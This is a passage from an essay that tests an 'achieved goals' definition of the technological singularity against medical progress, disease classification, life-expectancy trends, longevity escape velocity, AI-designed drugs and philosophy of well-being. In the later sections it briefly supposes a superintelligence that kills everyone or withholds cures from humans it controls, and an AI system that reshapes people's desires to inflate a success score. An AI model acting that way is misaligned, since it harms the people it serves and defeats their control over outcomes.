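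Yet some 10.6 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025, according to the latest WHO figures, reported by Wang (2026) in *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*. Shetty (2026) reports in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* that about 1.13 million died, down from 1.74 million in 2015. The rate of new cases fell by 14 per cent over those ten years, short of the 50 per cent WHO had aimed for. One reason is a shortage of money, as the world spent $6.6 billion on tuberculosis in 2025, 30 per cent of the annual sum that WHO wants by 2027. Another is that about a quarter of humanity carries the bacterium without being ill and can fall ill years later.

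Shetty reports that the rate of new tuberculosis cases fell by 1.6 per cent in the latest year, to 129 per 100,000 people. At that pace, the world would reach WHO's 50 per cent target in about 2059 and one case per million people, a common standard for elimination, in about 2470. So "tuberculosis is cured" became true in the 1950s on one reading, but if it means elimination, it is more than four centuries away at the current pace. The 2470 date is not a forecast, because a good vaccine could bring it forward by centuries.

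A cure can also stop working. Some strains of tuberculosis now resist the main drugs, and patients who have them need different and often longer treatment. The formula for the achieved-goals definition counts a goal as permanently achieved, so anyone who applies it to infections would need to recheck periodically whether each one is still curable.

The cure for hepatitis C is more recent. WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* dates the twelve-week treatment, which cures 95 per cent of patients, to 2015. American regulators had approved its best-known ingredient, sofosbuvir, in 2013. A course cost $84,000 at first, but generic versions later sold for less than $100 in some countries. Even so, WHO estimates that only 20 per cent of the people eligible for treatment since 2015 have received it. In 2024, 47 million people were living with the virus and about 240,000 died of it. Eleven million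 had been diagnosed but not treated.

New infections also fell by only 8 per cent between 2015 and 2024, to 0.9 million. At that rate, the 2024 number would not halve until about 2099. People who inject drugs account for around 44 per cent of new infections, and a patient who has recovered can catch the virus again, so tablets alone may not end the disease. But the gap between the second and third stages need not last decades. Egypt screened most of its adults, treated millions with locally made generics, and cut the share of people infected from about 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in roughly ten years.

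Official language can blur the difference between reducing a disease and ending it. WHO aims to "eliminate" viral hepatitis as a public health threat by 2030, which includes a target of 65 per cent fewer deaths than in 2015. That target could be met with hepatitis still killing more than a third as many people a year as it did in 2015, though someone who hears that it has been eliminated could reasonably think nobody dies of it.

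### Why "all diseases" has no fixed number

Checking a promise to cure all diseases requires a list of them, as well as a set of conventions for judging whether each has been cured. The WHO's International Classification of Diseases has about 17,000 categories in its current edition, including injuries and causes of death. Counts of rare diseases alone range from about 6,000 to more than 10,000, depending mainly on how finely the compilers divide them.

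Genetic diseases can be divided so finely that a category contains a single patient. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing medicine they had designed for his particular mutation. If every harmful mutation counts as a separate disease, nobody has a complete list of diseases, and babies are born with new ones every year.

Very rare diseases are also hard to check. Researchers cannot run a trial with 300 patients if only 30 exist. A year without cases doesn't prove much either. A disease that affects three babies a year on average will, by chance, affect none in about one year in twenty. If it affects one baby every five years on average, doctors would have to wait fifteen years without a case to be equally confident that it had gone.

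Committees also change which conditions count as diseases. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973, and WHO followed in 1990, so millions of healthy people were no longer classed as ill. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of American adults with the condition from 32 to 46 per cent without any change in their blood pressure. If the specialists had made the opposite change, the fall in patient numbers would have looked like a great medical advance.

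The dispute with the most at stake is whether ageing is a disease. Supporters of classifying it as one point out that it does harm, has biological causes and is the main risk factor for cancer, heart disease and dementia. They also argue that because regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, companies have little reason to develop a drug for ageing unless it counts as a condition. Opponents reply that a disease is a departure from normal health, whereas everyone ages, and that the label would turn every old person into a patient. WHO planned to include a code for "old age" in the current edition of its classification of diseases. After protests that this would encourage doctors to neglect older people, it replaced the term with one that refers to age-related decline in a person's capacities.

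If ageing is a disease, curing all disease means that hardly anyone would die except by accident, violence or choice. If it isn't, doctors could in principle cure every disease and people would still die in their nineties. A British doctor is allowed to give "old age" as the cause of death for a patient over 80, as one did for Queen Elizabeth II, so a country could partly meet this second version of the promise by recording more deaths as old age.

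Even a fixed list of diseases would go out of date. Covid-19 did not exist when WHO adopted its current classification of diseases in May 2019. People who live longer also get diseases that most of their ancestors died too young to develop. Alzheimer's disease affects roughly one in twenty Americans aged 65 to 74, but about a third of those over 85.

This is also why curing a single disease adds less to life than people expect. In adults, the yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. Halving the risk at every age therefore gives each person the risk of someone eight years younger, and adds about eight years to life expectancy. More generally, multiplying the risk by a fraction f adds about

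8 × log₂(1/f) years

Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States. If it vanished and nothing else changed, f would be 0.8 and the gain about 2.6 years, close to the three years or so that demographers have calculated from full mortality tables. Most of the people who would have died of cancer would soon die of something else. By the same formula, the lifespan of about 150 years that Amodei hopes for would require dividing the risk of death at every age by more than 400, unless a treatment changed how quickly that risk doubles with age.

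A forecaster could make the promise checkable by fixing the list of diseases it covers. The test could be whether the illness and death caused by the diseases in the 2026 edition of WHO's classification have fallen by 95 per cent in every region of the world. A new virus would then not count against the claim, but the world could meet the target while people were still ill with diseases not on the list.

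### Deaths and healthy years

A summary measure of how long or how well people live avoids the need to check a list of diseases one by one. The simplest is the number of deaths from disease, but it responds slowly and depends on how many old people there are. For hepatitis B, WHO reports that new chronic infections fell by 32 per cent between 2015 and 2024 while deaths rose by 17 per cent. Both can be true because most people now dying of liver cancer from hepatitis B caught the virus decades ago. Vaccination is already protecting the next generation, but deaths alone would make the campaign against the disease look as if it were failing.

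Life expectancy corrects for the age of the population. Statisticians take the death rates at every age in a single year and calculate how long a newborn would live on average if those rates never changed. The result summarizes present conditions, although people often read it as a forecast. It also does not measure illness that does not kill.

Healthy life expectancy counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Suppose a woman lives to 80 and has a chronic illness for her last ten years. If the illness has a weight of 0.3, those ten years count as seven, and she has 77 healthy years. With a weight of 0.6, she has 74. Researchers get the weights by describing people with different conditions to members of the public and asking which person is healthier. The result therefore depends partly on opinion, as the choice of weights for a list of goals does.

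WHO estimates that global life expectancy rose from 66.8 years in 2000 to 73.1 in 2019, and healthy life expectancy from 58.1 to 63.5. People gained about five healthy years, but the time they spent in poor health also grew, from 8.7 years to 9.6. If medicine were ending disease and not just postponing death, that time should shrink, so it is probably a better measure to watch than life expectancy.

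### The long rise in life expectancy

People who expect a medical breakthrough can cite the long rise in life expectancy. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel (2002) plotted women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure each year. It rose almost linearly, by nearly three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. Experts had repeatedly announced a limit and been wrong. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put it at 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed that age. Oeppen and Vaupel calculated that if the trend continued, the record would reach 100 in about six decades.

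The line has not fit the data as well since. It implies a life expectancy of about 90 years for 2024, but the figure was only 87.1 for women in Japan and about 88 for women in Hong Kong. The Japanese figure had risen by 2.5 years since 2000, less than half the increase the line implies.

In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied life expectancy from 1990 to 2019, before the pandemic, in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that improvement had slowed in most of these places. They concluded that, unless somebody finds a way to slow ageing, no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100.

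José Andrade and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by following generations instead of calendar years. In *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains*, they forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Gains from one generation to the next were 37 to 52 per cent smaller than for people born earlier in the century. More than half of the slowdown arose because deaths before the age of five had become so rare that preventing more of them could add little to life expectancy.

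Given this explanation, the slowdown is convincing evidence about existing medicine. But none of these data cover a treatment that slows ageing in people, so we cannot use them to predict what one would do. Forecasters who announced a ceiling before 2002 also had good data and sensible reasons.

We could recognise a singularity from life expectancy only if the rate of increase changed. Had the linear trend continued, women's life expectancy in the leading country would have risen by three months every year and reached 100 in the 2060s, but no year would have stood out from the one before.

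### Longevity escape velocity

The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, in *Escape Velocity* (2004), gave one answer to how fast medicine must improve. If medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, their expected death moves further away even as they age, and they have reached longevity escape velocity. Treatments that keep arriving in time are enough, even without a cure for ageing in advance.

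The mathematics is short. Let a person's yearly risk of death start at h and fall steadily at a rate c, so that after t years it is

h(t) = h × e^(−ct)

Adding up the risk over all future time gives a finite total, h/c. The chance of surviving a total risk of that size is

P(never dying) = e^(−h/c)

For h = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the total is 0.5 and the chance is about 61 per cent.

| Years from now | Yearly risk of death | Share still alive |
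|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.82% | 91% |
| 35 | 0.50% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 65% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 61% |

Average lifespan is then infinite, because most of the group never die. Yet no row of the table shows an abrupt change. The risk falls by 2 per cent a year throughout, and at the start the average person would notice only that slightly fewer friends had died. The infinity comes from averaging over an endless future, much like the harmless infinities that arise in calculating a mean time between failures.

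The average lifespan can be infinite even if everyone eventually dies. If the yearly risk of death after t years is 1/(100 + t), it also starts at 1 per cent and falls, but more and more slowly. The share still alive after t years is 100/(100 + t). Half the group die within a century, but a few live so long that the average is infinite.

Accidents would make the average lifespan in the first example finite. If the risk of death fell towards a floor of 1 in 2,000 a year instead of towards zero, the chance of never dying would drop from 61 per cent to zero, and the average lifespan would be about 1,260 years. Yet the first few generations would experience hardly any difference.

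Getting the risk to fall at all is the hard part, because it doubles every eight years as a person ages, a rise of about 9 per cent a year. Medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by more than 8 per cent a year just to keep a person's own risk constant, and by about 10 per cent a year to produce the 2 per cent fall in the example. In rich countries, death rates at older ages have typically fallen by 1 or 2 per cent a year. So escape velocity requires progress at least five times as fast as usual, sustained for the rest of people's lives.

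People could also easily announce a cure too early. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by more than a year between 2021 and 2022, from 76.4 to 77.5, as the country recovered from the pandemic. A careful statistician would want gains at that rate to continue for a decade or more among people who were already old, starting from a year when life expectancy was not unusually low.

### Promises to end disease

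Kurzweil predicts that by 2029, people who take good care of their health will gain a year of life expectancy for each year they live, which is known as escape velocity. This is the earliest deadline of any forecast discussed here. The prediction is hard to test because such people tend to be richer and fitter than average and would outlive their neighbours anyway.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within about a decade. In October 2026 he still saw no insurmountable obstacles to people's health benefiting from AI, according to The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He has not said which of the four stages he means.

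In 2016 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, pledged $3 billion over ten years towards helping scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. Including "manage" makes the goal far easier to achieve. Insulin has managed diabetes since the 1920s, and daily tablets manage HIV, so the goal was partly met before the pledge. The founders have since written that AI may allow them to reach it much sooner.

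Amodei's 2024 essay gave an unusually specific figure for cancer, a 95 per cent fall, but his later statements are looser. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help to cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In a video for investors that November, he expected four diseases to stop being major unsolved problems for medicine in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay had set a different goal for each of cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness, and had counted its timescale from the arrival of powerful AI. A disease can stop being a "major unsolved problem" at the first stage, as tuberculosis did seventy years ago.

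### Medicines designed with AI

By November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any medicine that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Several such medicines are in trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with an alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients.

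| Medicine | Condition | Stage | Result so far | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis, a skin disease | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69 to 71% of patients, against 11 to 13% on placebo | FDA decision in March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 since September 2026 | In phase 2, lung capacity rose 98 ml on the top dose and fell 20 ml on placebo | Results in about October 2029 |
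| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | None yet from phase 3 | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Stopped | Failed in an early trial | None |

Zasocitinib is clearly a good drug. It also beat its closest rival, completely clearing the skin of 35 per cent of patients compared with 14 per cent, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It is less clear whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. Its discoverers at the company Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and they targeted a protein that researchers already knew. Nimbus's head of research declines to say that it would be the first approved AI drug.

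Rentosertib has a better claim, because AI identified both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. The evidence that it works is weaker. The phase 2 trial had 71 patients, divided into several groups, and lasted twelve weeks. The new trial will treat about 320 people for a year.

Isomorphic Labs has the most money and the least evidence from patients. The Paper reported in October that the company planned to apply for its first human trial and begin it by the end of 2026. On 17 November, announcing $5 billion of new investment, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said that it had good laboratory results and that its programmes were still moving towards clinical trials.

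AI-designed drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage may not last into later phases. By the FDA's figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass phase 3, so about 6 in 100 pass all three. Raising the phase 1 pass rate to 90 per cent would bring the total only to about 8 in 100. Most drugs fail in later phases, usually because they don't help patients enough. A molecule can be safe and well designed and still act on a protein that has little to do with the disease.

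None of the three leading candidates would cure a disease the way the hepatitis C tablets do, so approving them all would not raise a strict count of cured diseases. Zasocitinib is a daily pill that controls psoriasis, GB-0895 is an injection given every six months, and the trials of rentosertib measure whether it preserves or improves breathing.

The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. If each one treated a different rare disease that had no treatment before, covering 7,000 such diseases would take 140 years. Covering them in a decade would take 700 approvals a year, or perhaps fewer, since some drugs will treat several diseases. If the world is on course to cure every disease by the mid-2030s, the number of approvals, or at least of successful phase 3 trials, should soon rise far above its present level.

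## Whose goals count, and whether a disaster could qualify

Even if doctors cured every disease on an agreed list and nobody disputed the figures, a critic could still deny that this was the singularity. Trials and death rates can show that people have achieved a goal, but the critic objects to defining the singularity by goals at all.

### If the machines kill everyone

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once people set machines to designing better machines. He thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, also considers extinction possible, but says it may not be the most frightening outcome. He imagines human-like minds serving as components of greater ones, some so devoted to their work that a person like them would be put in a mental hospital today.

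This suggests an argument against the achieved-goals definition:

1. By that definition, a singularity occurs only if technology fulfils a large share of human goals.
2. If a superintelligence kills everyone, technology does not fulfil them.
3. Good and Vinge, who did most to shape the idea, had such an outcome in view.
4. So the definition leaves out a case that the word ought to cover.

The second premise depends on how the goals are worded. Human extinction would reduce cancer deaths by more than the 95 per cent that Amodei hopes for, and it would score 100 per cent on a list made up entirely of absences, such as no disease, no poverty and no war. The people who write the list can prevent this by wording each goal in terms of the living, for example by requiring that most people reach 100 in good health. With that correction, both the premise and the objection hold.

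One reply uses the capability reading, under which having the means to achieve a goal is enough. On this reading, a society that became able to feed and heal everyone, then destroyed itself in a war, would have had its singularity before the war. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) describes a similar distinction in the philosophy of well-being, between "capabilities", which are what people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, and "functionings", which are the capabilities they have realised.

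This reply works for people who misuse their own power, but not for Good's case. If a superintelligence could cure every disease but refuses to, the humans under its control don't have the power to cure disease, just as a prisoner can't leave merely because the guard has a key. If we also counted the machine's power, extinction could qualify as a singularity. But the definition would then be about what technology can do, regardless of who controls it, which is close to Bostrom's technological maturity and has little to do with human goals.

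A better reply is to keep the word "singularity" neutral and give success a separate name. The science-fiction writer David Brin did this in his essay *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity* (Brin, 2009), which lists four possible futures: self-destruction, positive singularity, negative singularity and retreat. In a positive singularity, according to his definitions as quoted by Transpolitica, ordinary people can take part in spectacular advances and improve themselves dramatically if they wish. In a negative one, technology also skyrockets, but in ways that our generation would find "unpalatable" or "loathsome".

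Other writers use the word in a similarly neutral way. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation, described its task as making the consequences of an intelligence explosion good rather than bad. That task would make little sense if the definition ruled out a bad explosion. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom avoids the problem by sorting scenarios by outcome into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

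A neutral definition of "singularity" is also more practical. Brin argues that nobody can prove in advance which path is more likely. If the word meant only the good outcome, it would be contradictory to say that a singularity killed people, and those living through the arrival of superintelligence might have to wait decades to learn whether it was a singularity.

In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2016) describes the singularity as change too rapid for people to predict or control. He considers it neither good nor evil in itself, but suggests that people might experience it only because they had failed to stay in control. People who achieved all their goals and stayed in control throughout would therefore have had a singularity by the achieved-goals definition, but not in Cannon's sense.

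Anyone who uses "singularity" neutrally, so that it could include a disaster, has to accept that a list of achieved goals can define a positive singularity but not the singularity itself. Even the definition of a positive singularity needs to add Brin's condition that nothing be compulsory, because a government could otherwise meet many health targets by forcing treatment on people who had refused it.

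### Who writes the list

Some people's goals are incompatible with other people's. One person hopes to live forever, while another thinks a society without death would stagnate. Suppose a list of 20 equally weighted goals includes five such pairs of opposites. Technology can fulfil at most 15 of the 20, so the highest possible score is 75 per cent. Competitive goals also limit the score. If everyone wants to be among the richest tenth, no technology can satisfy more than one person in ten.

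Even when no goals conflict, a critic can argue that the date of the singularity is a matter of taste, because the choice of goals and weights expresses values. People with different values will make different choices, and no observation will show that one of them is right. Transpolitica describes a similar difficulty for engineers who want AI to be beneficent towards humans. Philosophers, poets, theologians, politicians and engineers would all give them different accounts of beneficence.

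Researchers who study well-being have had to answer this criticism too. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about causes or correlations a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. An example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Researchers can test it, but only after deciding whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, life satisfaction, or functioning well. "Faster computers help people achieve more of their goals" is also a mixed claim if somebody has to decide which goals count.

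The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to keep such judgements out of their work. They could do so by making their claims conditional, for example by saying that if well-being is life satisfaction, then commuting reduces it. Similarly, a statistician could report that the singularity came in 2040 according to Amodei's list but has not come according to Boyle's, without preferring either list.

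Alexandrova replies that this only moves the value judgement, since somebody still has to choose which conditional claims to investigate. Asking what the community means by well-being doesn't settle the choice, because its members disagree. Scientists can't investigate every account, because there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God and as a meditative state. They also can't leave the choice to philosophers and then study only the facts, because value judgements recur throughout the research. Someone who measures health, for example, has to decide how bad each illness is.

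She also thinks that scientists learn about values from facts. Psychologists came to regard a child's attachment to a carer as crucial to its well-being partly because they had seen what happened to orphans in institutions. Someone who has studied patients with chronic pain may have good reason to give pain relief more weight than an outsider would.

Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they hold such a view. A civil servant told her of a Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply "what evaluation means". She proposes that researchers state their value judgements openly, check whether the result depends on them and, if it does, consult the people concerned.

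This example applies the second rule to an invented list of four goals. The first four rows below show how much weight three people give to each goal, and the last two show each person's total when technology achieves several of the goals within the chosen period.

| Goals achieved | Doctor | Mathematician | Space enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures for most diseases | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| An end to extreme poverty | 30% | 20% | 25% |
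| Proofs of the famous open conjectures | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A permanent town on Mars | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Cures and an end to poverty | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Cures, an end to poverty and the proofs | 90% | 90% | 60% |

With a threshold of 60 per cent, only the doctor would count the cures and the end of poverty as a singularity. If the proofs came as well, all three would count the result as one, although they would still disagree about what mattered most. All three would also agree that the proofs alone were not enough. So people with different values would dispute some dates for the singularity, but not all.

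Real measures of well-being sometimes disagree. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their everyday emotions. Kahneman later helped revise that finding, because most people's emotional well-being keeps rising with income. But a government relying on the 2010 results would have had to choose a measure before it could say whether more money made well-off people better off.

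For such cases she recommends public deliberation that includes scholars, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a sample of the people it will affect. Her example is the British statistics office, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. Its measure combined reports of happiness and life satisfaction with figures such as life expectancy. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova calls it "clunky and inelegant" but a decent reflection of the answers. She thinks such research can be legitimate without the one true theory of well-being, but it must be open and inclusive.

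This is a good answer for Britain, but it is harder to apply to the singularity, which is supposed to transform human affairs everywhere and permanently. The people concerned include everyone alive and everyone born later, and people who have not been born cannot be surveyed. A published list could still have authority for the people who helped to write it, but it would only let them say that technology had met their own goals, not humanity's.

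### Wonders that become routine

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman observes that people go quickly from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel, and from amazement at a life-saving diagnosis to wondering when it will find the cure. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine", he writes, and then the minimum people expect.

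If he is right, people might never recognise a singularity of achieved goals. Suppose a society always has ten unmet goals, because every decade technology fulfils six of them and people think of six more. After a century technology has fulfilled 60 goals, but people still have ten unmet goals, just as they did at the start, and at no time have they felt that most goals had been achieved.

The remedy is to write down the list of goals and date it. Technology then reaches 60 per cent of the first list within ten years, whatever people have come to expect since. Altman imagines that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, which we play as games because we have plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries. The farmer sees an achievement that the office worker overlooks, because the farmer is still using the old list.

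A dated list works only if others can check whether its goals have been met, as they can with "enough food for every child." "Everyone is satisfied with their life" would not work, because satisfaction depends partly on expectations, which would have risen along with everything else.

People may also fail to be amazed because they have not been paying attention. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks people are busy, pick up a few easy benefits from AI, take those for granted and don't notice how much is left. He denies that they have grown used to AI. Vinge expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster as the singularity approached. He recalled that new ideas took decades to spread in the 1960s but seemed to take about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. On his view, public indifference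 to remarkable advances could be a sign that the singularity is near, so a lack of amazement is poor evidence either way.

### Getting people to want less

Technology could also close the gap between people's wishes and their lives by changing the wishes. If someone put a drug in the water supply that removed every unmet desire, including desires to be cured, to learn or to travel, a definition based on the share of desires satisfied would give a score that rose from low to 100 per cent in a day, even though just as many people would have cancer.

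The philosopher Jon Elster studied a milder version of this. His chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), from a book first published in 1983, is named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when people adjust their wants to what they can get. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm once it stops wanting them, even though it stopped because it could not have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

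The economist Amartya Sen raised the same problem about poverty. Ingrid Robeyns's chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, on LibreTexts, quotes him saying that a hungry, homeless and ill person can still rank high in happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen concluded that happiness and satisfied desires are the wrong measure of how well people live.

It is unclear how common this is. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970. Burchardt found that, among those who could stay in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But David Clark found only limited support for the idea in studies of developing countries. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders can mistake a lack of options, or a sensible trade-off between two goods, for a lack of ambition.

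Technology subtler than the drug can also have such effects. Altman gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences that override long-term ones. A company that wanted to claim a high score could find it cheaper to change people's preferences than to solve their problems.

If the list of goals is fixed in advance and includes curing cancer, making patients content with cancer doesn't count as achieving that goal. But fixing the list doesn't help if people had already lowered their goals before it was written. Robeyns points out that people whom society has taught to aim low may leave out things they could have, even when they choose the list democratically.

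Ageing may be such a case. Many people say that they would not want to live to 150. By Elster's test, this preference is adaptive if they gave up wanting a longer life because they thought it impossible. Khader's definition is stricter, counting a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that did not favour flourishing, and we do not think the person would have formed it under better ones. A wish to die at 90 after a full life may well not be adaptive by her definition, but deciding whether it is requires another value judgement. Still, people sometimes list goals that seem impossible. Bacon and Boyle both asked for longer life when nobody had any idea how to provide it.

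A fixed list also keeps goals that people later reject for good reasons. A list of diseases to cure drawn up by American psychiatrists in 1950 would have included homosexuality, and a treatment that "cured" it would have raised the score. The people who maintain the list should therefore be able to remove a goal. They could require that the reason for removing it be unrelated to how hard it is to achieve, and that nobody engineered the change of mind to improve the score. The psychiatrists' decision to drop homosexuality from their list of disorders could pass that test, unlike the fox's change of mind.

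### A thousand years of success

If a society had a thousand equally important goals and achieved one every year, it would achieve them all in a thousand years. Disease, poverty and ignorance would be gone, but no generation would have lived through an upheaval, because each grew up in a world only slightly better than its parents'.

If the singularity is simply the achievement of human goals, this society has had one. Most people would probably disagree, because a turning point has to happen quickly enough for someone to notice it. The time limit T in the formula for the achieved-goals definition also excludes this society, because in any twenty years it achieves twenty goals, or 2 per cent of its list, far below a threshold of 60 per cent.

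After the repair, the definition requires a measured quantity to rise fast enough. Achieving 60 per cent of the goals in twenty years means an average of 3 percentage points a year, thirty times the rate in the thousand-year society. Like the computing-growth definition, the repaired definition depends on a curve and a threshold, but its curve shows the percentage of goals achieved instead of calculations per second.

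Exponential growth has no special point, but a score that cannot exceed 100 per cent has to level off, so its progress is fastest somewhere along the way. If the score follows Modis's S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, it rises fastest at 50 per cent and climbs from 20 to 80 per cent in (2 ln 4)/α, or about 2.8/α, years, where α is the curve's steepness. It makes that climb within twenty years only if α is at least 0.14. The curve therefore shows when progress was fastest, but not how fast it must be to count as a singularity.

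The right time limit also depends on who is judging the change. Archaeologists speak of a Neolithic Revolution, although farming took thousands of years to spread. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so a thousand years of its history is like three months in an eighty-year life. A historian in the distant future might see the thousand-year society as a sudden break. T reflects the viewpoint of people living through the change, for whom a decade is long and a millennium is far beyond their lifetimes. Transpolitica sets the limit at about a decade from the start of the change.

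Altman is more relaxed about speed, writing that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and will probably feel manageable to live through. But he expects the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time, so his gentle singularity is still fast by the standards of the thousand-year society. Vinge found the event frightening partly because it was so close, and he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

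### What a dog would leave off the list

If dogs could list their goals, they might include food, walks, warmth and company, all of which people have given many dogs. The list would not include writing, music or mathematics, so measuring progress by the dogs' goals would leave out the changes that most distinguish human life from a dog's.

People who expect a prediction horizon think that we are in the dog's position, because minds far greater than ours would value things we cannot conceive of. A list of goals written today would therefore omit what mattered most about the singularity, and technology could transform everything without fulfilling any item on it. The Australian writer Damien Broderick (2012) describes the same problem for forecasters, writing that beyond the singularity there is no pattern of reasoned expectation, "merely — opacity".

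Even the goals we can name may lose their meaning. Vinge considers what would happen if people got the immortality they hoped for. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. If it did grow, it might become so much greater that it felt little kinship with the person who had wanted to live forever. And if minds could copy themselves and merge, it might be unclear who had survived. Our ideas about persons might not be enough to decide whether the original person's goal had been achieved. Vinge thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

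The best reply is that a list of goals can be useful without being complete. A doctor can diagnose measles from a few symptoms without listing everything the virus does. If disease and poverty ended only with a transformation of the kind Vinge describes, their end would be a reliable sign of it. Vinge also thought that much of what we value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost, so some of today's goals should still make sense afterwards. But this reply makes the list a proxy, and someone would have to show that the goals would be met only if the transformation happened. In the golden age Vinge describes without superhuman minds, they would be met without it.

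We could instead add an open item to the list, such as "whatever people would want if they understood more". That would cover goals nobody has imagined, but nobody could check it in advance. It would also remove the protection that a fixed list gives against rising expectations and manipulated desires, because an AI system that had changed what people want could claim that they now understood more. More general goals, such as health and knowledge, are a compromise. They are likely to outlast specific ones like a cure for leukaemia, but it is harder to agree on whether anyone has achieved them.

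### The repaired definition

The repairs leave the formula for the achieved-goals definition unchanged, but it now defines only a positive singularity, and only relative to a list that named people published on a given date. Each goal must describe a condition of living people, nobody may impose the results by force, and the listmakers may remove a goal only for reasons they have made public.

Disagreement, rising expectations, changed desires and slow success all lead to amendments of this kind. These make the definition longer and tie each date to a particular list of goals, but people could still use it. The disaster objection is more serious, because no rewording of the goals would make human extinction count as achieving them. The achieved-goals definition therefore fails to describe the singularity that Good and Vinge had in mind, though it still describes the outcome they hoped for.

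The objection about unimagined goals defeats the definition only for those who, like Vinge, think a singularity must put the future beyond our understanding. Someone who mainly wants to know whether people will stop dying of cancer can accept the objection and still keep the list of goals.

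## Whether faster computing brings human goals closer

If growth in computing power reliably produced the results people want, the two definitions of the singularity would describe much the same event, and the choice between them would hardly matter. We could track progress in medicine, for example, by measuring computing power. Medicine is a good test of this link because computing has improved enormously and almost every list of human goals includes curing disease.

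### Fewer medicines for each dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They compared the number of new drugs American regulators approved each year with drug companies' research spending, adjusted for inflation. Between 1950 and 2010 the number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years, an 80-fold fall in all. They called this trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

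Over the same sixty years, drug companies got far fewer drugs for their money, even though they had far better tools. The price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules a year.

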